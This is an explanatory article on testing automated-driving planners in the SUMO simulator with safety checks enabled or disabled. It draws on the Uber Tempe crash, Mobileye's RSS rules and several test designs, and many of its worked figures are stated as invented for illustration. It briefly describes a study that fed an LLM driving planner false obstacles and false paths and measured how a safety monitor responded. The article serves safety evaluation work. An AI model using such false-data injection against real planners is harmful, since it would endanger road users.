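Many other countries follow UN Regulation No. 152 for cars and vans. Its original version, in force since 2020, requires emergency braking to work for vehicles ahead at speeds of 10 to 60 km/h. The upper limit (about 37 mph) is well below the speeds in the US rule. An evaluator who wants to represent a car with emergency braking therefore has to choose a specific car and year.

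### A counterpart switched off on the road: the Tempe crash

A car can also have a safeguard that is switched off while the planner drives. On the evening of March 18, 2018, an Uber test vehicle in Tempe, Arizona, struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road. The vehicle was a Volvo XC90 with City Safety, but Uber had set it up so that Volvo's collision warning and emergency braking switched off whenever Uber's driving system took over.

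NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) gives two technical reasons. Volvo's and Uber's radars operated on the same frequencies, so each could have misread the other's signals. The brake module also had no way to prioritize conflicting commands from the two systems.

The press first reported a different reason. According to Fox Business' *Uber Arizona fatality*, Uber had told investigators that emergency braking was off while the car was under computer control, to reduce the risk of erratic driving. That explanation fits Uber's system better than Volvo's. When Uber's system detected an emergency that called for very hard braking, it waited one second before acting, in case the alarm was false or the operator took over. If its maximum permitted braking of 0.71 g (about 7 m/s²) could no longer prevent the crash, it did not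 brake that hard to lessen the impact.

Uber had some reason to worry about unnecessary braking. Its test vehicles had been in 37 earlier crashes and incidents in autonomous mode, and in 25 of them another vehicle hit the test vehicle from behind. The count doesn't show how many of the 25 followed sudden braking.

In Tempe, the system detected the woman 5.6 s before impact but never classified her as a pedestrian. It switched between vehicle, bicycle and unknown object, and each time it switched, it discarded the record of her movement, so it couldn't predict that she would cross the car's path. It recognized the emergency 1.2 s before impact and then waited for one second. The operator, who had been looking down at her phone, began to steer 0.02 s before the car hit the woman at 39 mph.

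Volvo later simulated how City Safety would have responded. Its engineers varied the woman's walking speed and angle to produce 20 versions of the crash. Without any reaction from the driver, the system avoided the collision in 17 of them, because slowing the car gave her time to walk clear. In the other three, it reduced the impact speed to below 10 mph.

These results probably overstate the system's performance, because Volvo assumed that the sensors worked perfectly. The outcome is also hard to reconcile with the system's stated limits. City Safety could reduce speed by up to 28 mph for a pedestrian, but slowing from about 43 mph to below 10 requires a reduction of more than 33 mph. The car was also traveling slightly above 43 mph, the maximum speed at which the pedestrian function worked.

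Physical tests give the simulation some support. The British research center Thatcham Research recreated the crash on a closed course, with the same model of car and a dummy pushing a bicycle. The car either avoided the dummy or slowed considerably before hitting it. In European safety tests, a Volvo sedan with the same generation of equipment avoided a crossing adult at up to 37 mph. The Board was more cautious than Volvo's numbers might suggest, concluding that a standard XC90 "might have prevented or at least mitigated" the crash.

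The Board named the operator's failure to watch the road, not the disabled automatic braking, as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment and weak supervision of its operators as contributing factors. An attentive operator would have had 2 to 4 seconds to notice the woman and react. But the Board also found that disabling Volvo's systems without fully replacing them had removed a layer of protection and increased the risk of testing on public roads. How much losing one layer matters depends on the layers that remain, and Uber had weakened another about five months before the crash by cutting the operators in each vehicle from two to one.

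Uber's XC90s had an emergency brake that worked when a person drove but was off when the planner drove. If Uber's engineers had tested the planner in a simulator with that brake switched on, their results would not have represented the car in automated mode. To choose the right setting, an evaluator needs to know which safeguards stay active in that mode, not just which ones the car's specification lists.

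Whether a safeguard exists can also change during development. When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it had moved its own radars to a different frequency, and Volvo's warning and braking systems stayed on while Uber's system drove. Uber had also changed its software to allow hard braking even when that would only soften an impact. A collision rate measured with all checks off would have described the car less accurately after these changes than before.

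### A close counterpart: formal distance rules

Some automated vehicles have a safety layer that resembles SUMO's check much more closely than an emergency brake does. The best-known design is responsibility-sensitive safety (RSS), which Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua of the driver-assistance company Mobileye proposed in 2017. It defines a minimum safe distance for each situation and a required response when the distance is too short. Its rules cover following distance, sideways distance, right of way and places where the car's view is blocked.

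The rule for following another car assumes the worst during a response time t. The follower, at speed v, accelerates at up to a for that time and only then brakes, at no less than b. The leader, at speed V, brakes at up to B. The minimum distance between the bumpers is

d = vt + ½at² + (v + at)²/(2b) − V²/(2B),

or zero if the result is negative. With a = 0 and t = τ, this is the same calculation as SUMO's inequality for the safe speed, except that SUMO adds its minimum gap.

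The choice of braking rates makes a big difference. RSS normally assumes that the leader may brake much harder than the follower is certain to. Suppose, for illustration, that t = 0.5 s, a = 2.6 m/s², b = 4.5 m/s² and B = 9 m/s², while SUMO uses its defaults of τ = 1 s and a braking rate of 4.5 m/s² for both cars.

| Follower / leader | RSS distance | SUMO distance, with minimum gap |
|---|---|---|
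| 14 m/s / 10 m/s | 27.8 m | 27.2 m |
| 20 m/s / 20 m/s | 38.5 m | 22.5 m |

The first row is the earlier car-following example, where the two rules intervene at almost the same distance. With the checks off, that example ends in a crash, but a real car with RSS would have started to brake well before then if it had detected the car ahead. Such a test measures the collision rate of a car that nobody intends to deploy, and that rate could be far higher than the deployed car's.

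The second row shows a less obvious omission. Suppose a planner follows 30 m behind a leader and both drive at 20 m/s. With the checks off, the planner gets a good result. With these RSS settings, the distance is too short, so the safety layer would brake until the car had dropped back. If the planner then closed the gap, the layer would brake again. A test with the checks off leaves out these interventions and their effect on travel time, passengers and the cars behind, even in runs without a collision.

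Switching SUMO's checks on wouldn't reveal this either, because SUMO accepts any gap above 22.5 m in this case. Its checks approximate RSS reasonably well in the first row but poorly in the second. Other RSS settings would change the result. For example, if the engineers can count on the follower braking at 6 m/s² instead of 4.5, the RSS distance at 20 m/s falls from 38.5 m to about 26 m.

The two also use different information. Mobileye's rules guarantee that the car won't cause a collision, but only if its information about other road users is accurate enough and its assumptions about their braking hold. SUMO's check always uses the true positions, even when the planner's estimates are wrong. On a real car, the planner and the safety layer may rely on the same sensors and software, so one mistake can affect both. In Tempe, Uber's system did not place the woman even partly in the car's path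 until 1.5 s before impact. A distance rule that used the same predictions would not have called for braking before then.

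## Test designs that measure the planner and the whole system

SUMO's checks are usually too lenient a substitute for a car's own safeguard, and switching them off leaves that safeguard out of the test. But evaluators can choose from six test designs to learn about the planner, the whole car or both. The examples below apply these designs to an imaginary planner, with invented results. The planner drives through 1,000 city scenarios and sends SUMO a target speed, and sometimes a lane change, every 0.1 s.

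### Paired runs

The evaluator runs each scenario twice from the same starting traffic and random seed, once with the checks on and once with them off, and should change nothing else. Speed mode 31 with lane-change mode 512 (checks on) pairs well with speed mode 102 and lane-change mode 0 (checks off), because both settings keep the car's physical limits and stop SUMO from changing lanes on its own. With the default lane-change mode, 1621, the runs with checks on would include lane changes that the planner never requested.

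| | Collision, checks on | No collision, checks on | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collision, checks off | 3 | 37 | 40 |
| No collision, checks off | 1 | 959 | 960 |
| Total | 4 | 996 | 1,000 |

The pairs give the three quantities in a(1 − c) + h. The planner alone collides in 4% of scenarios (a), the checks prevent 37 of those 40 collisions (c = 92.5%), and they cause one new collision (h = 0.1%). The team can claim that its planner collides in 4% of these scenarios and that SUMO's checks hide most of the collisions, but it can claim a rate of 0.4% for the real car only if the car's safeguard works about as well as SUMO's checks.

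The single new collision is weak evidence that the checks do harm, because the two runs may have diverged by chance. The team should repeat that scenario using several seeds, with the checks on and off.

Pairing runs doubles the computing time, which matters most when the planner is a language model. Language models can give different answers to the same prompt, so two runs may diverge before any safety check intervenes. The evaluator can prevent this by storing the model's answers from the first run and reusing them in the second as long as the prompts are identical.

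### A control planner that never reacts

A control planner ignores other traffic and always requests its desired speed. It is easy to build in SUMO because, according to the developer's reply in *A question about setSpeed command*, a speed command stays in force until the user resets it. On a route with turns, the planner must also request the lanes it needs.

Suppose the control planner collides in 5 of the 1,000 scenarios with the checks on. The imagined planner's 4 collisions are then not evidence of good planning, because a planner that makes no decisions about traffic does almost as well. With the checks off, the control planner collides in 620 scenarios and the imagined planner in 40, so the team can claim that its planner resolves most of the conflicts in these scenarios. If the control planner had collided in only 45, the scenarios would have been too easy to show much.

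An experiment in *A Real-Time Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filter for Motion Planning* (2025) comes close to this design. It tested a filter on a driving policy that hadn't finished training. The policy ran five times for 30 s in each of four traffic scenarios. Without the filter, it averaged 28.6, 26.2, 11.0 and 7.0 collisions per run. With the filter, it had none in any scenario. This is good evidence for the filter, but it also means that collision counts with the filter on couldn't have shown that a fully trained policy was better than this one.

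### Logging what the checks change

With the checks on, the evaluator can record how often they change a command, how early and by how much. SUMO doesn't report this directly. Hriday, in *SUMO speed mode safety check result at intersections*, asked how to tell whether a command had broken one of the junction rules. The vehicle values listed in SUMO's *Command 0xa4* include no such signal, so users have to work it out from other values.

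| Function | What it returns |
|---|---|
| getSpeed | the vehicle's speed in the previous step |
| getFollowSpeed | the speed that the driver model considers safe behind a given leader |
| getSpeedWithoutTraCI | the speed the vehicle would drive without the planner's speed command |
| getLaneChangeState | the lane-change state before and after SUMO takes the planner's request into account |
| getAcceleration | the acceleration in the previous step |

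The evaluator should read the safe speed, send the command, advance the simulation by one step and only then read the executed speed. This order matters because TraCI commands run before the vehicles move, as Jakob (2020) explained in *getSpeed vs. getFollowSpeed*. At that point, getSpeed still returns the old speed, while getFollowSpeed returns a prediction of the speed SUMO is about to compute.

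The commanded and executed speeds can differ even when no safety check has acted. Suppose the car is driving at 10 m/s on an empty road and the planner commands 14 m/s. With SUMO's default acceleration limit of 2.6 m/s², the car reaches only 10.26 m/s after 0.1 s. The evaluator should first calculate the speed that the physical limits allow, and count only a reduction below that speed as a possible intervention. Even that reduction could be due to the speed limit or a bend rather than a safety check.

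The size of the reduction can also understate the planner's error. In the earlier car-following example, the planner commands 14 m/s and the safe speed is about 11.5 m/s. With a step of 0.1 s and an emergency limit of 9 m/s², SUMO can cut the speed by only 0.9 m/s in the first step. The log should also include the safe speed, so that readers can see the command was about 2.5 m/s too high.

SUMO's output is more explicit for lane changes. In *Collision awarness*, Lu (2022) asked how to recognize a coming collision. Erdmann recommended getLaneChangeState, which flags blocked and overlapping lane changes, and getFollowSpeed for speed changes. These functions don't fully cover junctions and roundabouts, which were Lu's main interest. SUMO can list the vehicles whose paths conflict with the ego vehicle's at a junction, but the evaluator has to work out whether the command was safe.

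Hard braking is fairly easy to detect. SUMO prints a warning when a vehicle brakes at its emergency limit, but Jakob (2022), in *Traci*, confirmed that users can't retrieve warnings through the control interface. They can instead read the program's error output or monitor accelerations. A developer replying to Krefting (2021), in *help*, added that any braking between the normal and emergency limits indicates a critical situation. At the default settings, a log of warnings alone would miss a car that braked at 8 m/s².

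A count of interventions also doesn't show how severe they were. *Synergistic Simplex* recorded whether its safety layer released the throttle or made an emergency stop. With lane information from the planner's side, the layer could identify some falsely reported obstacles as outside the car's lane. Many emergency stops then became throttle releases, an improvement that a total count could have missed.

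### After the first intervention

Suppose the checks change at least one of the imagined planner's commands in 310 of the 1,000 runs. The team can claim that SUMO changed the planner's commands in 31% of scenarios, but not that the planner would have crashed in 31% of scenarios without the checks.

Some of those 310 planners' decisions may have been reasonable. In the car-following example, SUMO intervenes when the bumpers are 17.5 m apart. A planner might have held its speed until they were 10 m apart and then braked at 2 m/s², matching the leader's speed with 6 m left between the cars. Because SUMO intervenes first, the evaluator never sees this.

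Once a check has acted, the run is no longer on the path the planner would have taken. The car is slower and has more space, so the planner may avoid mistakes it would otherwise have made. Or the planner may keep commanding 14 m/s and the check may reduce that command 50 times in 5 s, which counts one mistake 50 times. Later interventions therefore aren't independent evidence. The evaluator should use the run as the unit of analysis and report the first intervention separately, since only that one arises from a situation the planner reached without help.

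If the simulator can save its state, the evaluator can resume the drive from the first intervention twice, once with the check on and once with it off. This gives the same information as a paired run without repeating the first part of the drive. Terrosi and colleagues used a similar method when they replayed drives.

### 38.9% flagged, 8.9% collided

The language-model planner in *DURA-CPS* shows that the difference between alarms and collisions can reveal little. The planner, an 11-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2, chose maneuvers at a four-way junction without traffic lights in CARLA. When the monitor predicted that the car would come too close to another road user, it raised an alarm, which triggered the emergency brake.

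Srinivasan, Patapati and colleagues ran each scenario 15 times. In two of the scenarios they attacked the planner with false data, either an obstacle that didn't exist or a false path for a real car.

| Scenario | Runs with an alarm | Runs with a collision |
|---|---|---|
| Light traffic | 1 | 0 |
| Congested | 3 | 1 |
| Conflicting traffic | 5 | 2 |
| False obstacle | 13 | 1 |
| False path | 9 | 3 |
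| Pedestrian crossing | 4 | 1 |
| All 90 runs | 35 (38.9%) | 8 (8.9%) |

With 15 runs, a single collision changes the collision rate by 6.7 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval is about 0.2% to 32% for 1 collision in 15 runs and about 4% to 48% for 3 in 15. These intervals overlap so much that the study can't rank the scenarios by danger.

At least 27 of the 35 runs with an alarm ended safely, and the number is higher if any of the 8 collisions happened in runs without an alarm. The table doesn't show how many did, so subtracting 8 from 35 doesn't establish that the emergency brake prevented 27 crashes.

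More importantly, some of those runs might have ended harmlessly without the emergency brake, and in others the brake may have added to the danger. The planner often braked or swerved sharply in response to the false obstacle, and the monitor flagged that reaction. The system then braked as hard as it could, which would do little to prevent the car from being hit from behind and may even have caused some of the 8 collisions.

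The researchers judged the brake's success partly by inspecting near misses by hand. They report that it failed mainly when danger developed too quickly or came from the side. A paired test would repeat the 90 runs with the monitor on and the brake off. If 14 of those runs ended in a collision, the brake's net effect would be 6 runs, or 6.7 percentage points, rather than 30 points.

A run could fail without a collision. In three of the runs with a false path, the planner became so cautious that the car never found a gap and the simulation timed out.

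### Silent checks

A silent check calculates and records what it would have done, but lets the planner's command through. In SUMO, the evaluator can switch off the safe-speed check and still read the safe speed at every step. The evaluator can also use getSpeedWithoutTraCI, since reading it doesn't affect the vehicle's speed (Jakob, 2020, *Speed output with 'SetDecel = 0'*).

This design keeps the car on the planner's own path for the whole run. If it records the same checks as the intervention log, it should flag the same 310 runs, because the two designs run identically until the first unsafe command. The evaluator can now see how each flagged run ends. Suppose 39 of the 310 end in a collision and 271 don't, and one unflagged run also ends in a collision. The team can claim that its planner avoided a collision in 87% of the runs SUMO flagged, perhaps with some help from other drivers. The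 team still doesn't know how many of the 39 collisions an active check would have prevented, which the paired runs measure.

A complete silent check needs more than the safe speed, which covers only the car ahead. The leader that SUMO reports is also valid only until the next lane change. In speed mode 102, SUMO's driver model ignores right of way and red lights even without a speed command, so getSpeedWithoutTraCI probably doesn't reflect them. The evaluator has to program checks for right of way and red lights separately or use a mode that leaves those rules on.

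The number of flagged runs also depends on how cautious the check is. SUMO's safe speed allows for the vehicle ahead braking hard. *Sampling-Based Safety Filter with Probabilistic Restrictiveness Guarantee* (Park, Sung and Ahn, 2026) proposes a filter that simulates many sequences of steering and speed commands that could follow the planner's command, and rejects that command only if it finds no safe sequence. If 5% of the possible sequences were safe, 100 independent samples would miss all of them about 0.6% of the time.

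If such a filter ran without intervening, it would flag fewer harmless situations than SUMO's check. It would also flag some crashes later, because it raises no warning while a safe way out exists, even if the planner doesn't take it. An evaluator could record both checks in the same run with little extra work.

### Removing one check at a time

A paired test shows the combined effect of all the checks. To find out which of them the planner depends on, the evaluator can start with everything on and remove one at a time. The imagined planner might give these results in the same 1,000 scenarios:

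| Removed | Speed mode | Lane-change mode | Collisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 31 | 512 | 4 |
| Safe speed | 30 | 512 | 22 |
| Right of way and red lights | 39 | 512 | 11 |
| Speed limit | 95 | 512 | 5 |
| Lane-change check | 31 | 0 | 6 |
| All of these | 102 | 0 | 40 |

The team can claim that its planner depends most on the safe-speed check, which suggests working on how the planner follows other cars. Removing only the lane-change check adds just two collisions, but that doesn't show that the planner's lane changes are almost safe. Removing each check separately adds 28 collisions in total, while removing them all at once adds 36. The other 8 are probably collisions that more than one check could have prevented. For example, when the planner cuts into a short gap, the lane-change check can block the maneuver. If that check is off, the safe-speed check may still slow the car in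 time.

Speed checks can't always prevent a collision after an unsafe lane change. In *Collisions even with collision avoidance?*, Sanghvi (2022) reported a collision that occurred in lane-change mode 256 with all the default speed checks on, but not in mode 512. Erdmann explained that mode 256 can allow a situation too dangerous for the speed checks to resolve.

Turning on one check at a time, with the others off, would show what each can do alone. Measuring every combination of the four items in the table takes 16 settings, or 16,000 runs. Most teams could start with the six settings above and test further combinations only where the separate effects don't add up to the combined effect.

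*Towards Responsible AI* (2025) describes a related comparison for automated parking. The researchers ran 20 arrangements of pedestrians for 20 s each with only a safety shield, with only an emergency brake, and with both. If both systems triggered, the emergency brake took priority. In one example, the shield acted earlier and braked more gently than the emergency brake, so the brake may rarely have needed to act in the combined runs. Runs with neither system would be needed to show how many of the 20 arrangements were dangerous for the planner alone.

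### Replacing SUMO's check with the car's own safeguard

To estimate how the whole car will perform, the evaluator switches off SUMO's collision checks and puts a model of the real safeguard between the planner and the simulated car. The model receives the planner's command and changes it only when the real system would. A model of an emergency brake needs a sensor range, detection errors, a rule for when to act, a delay and a maximum deceleration.

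These details can determine whether the car crashes. Suppose a car is driving at 20 m/s toward a stationary one, and its braking system triggers 1.4 s before impact, as Volvo's did in the simulation of the Tempe crash. The car has 28 m left and, braking at 9 m/s², stops in about 22 m. If the brakes take 0.3 s to respond, the car travels another 6 m before slowing and hits the stationary car at about 2 m/s. On a wet road that allows only 6 m/s², it hits at 8 m/s even without the delay. SUMO's check brakes much earlier and would have prevented both collisions.

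Detection errors need particular care because their effect depends on how long they last. If the model misses the obstacle in a random 5% of time steps, it will usually detect it again 0.1 s later, so the errors have hardly any effect. A real sensor or classifier may miss the same object throughout the approach. If that happens in 5% of encounters, one dangerous approach in 20 gets no emergency braking. The model should also brake for things that aren't there, or the test will leave out the collisions that the safeguard causes.

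Suppose the imagined planner has 24 collisions in 1,000 scenarios with the most likely settings, and between 19 and 31 when the team varies the delay, grip and detection errors within plausible limits. The team can then claim a collision rate of roughly 2 to 3% for this planner with this brake in SUMO's traffic, which is far above the 0.4% with SUMO's checks and below the 4% without them. The claim depends on the accuracy of the brake model, so the team should first compare the model with track tests of the real brake.

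If the manufacturer can provide the safeguard's actual software, the evaluator can connect it to the simulator instead. Its sensor input still needs realistic errors. If the planner and the safeguard share a sensor in the real car, both should receive the same errors from it in the test.
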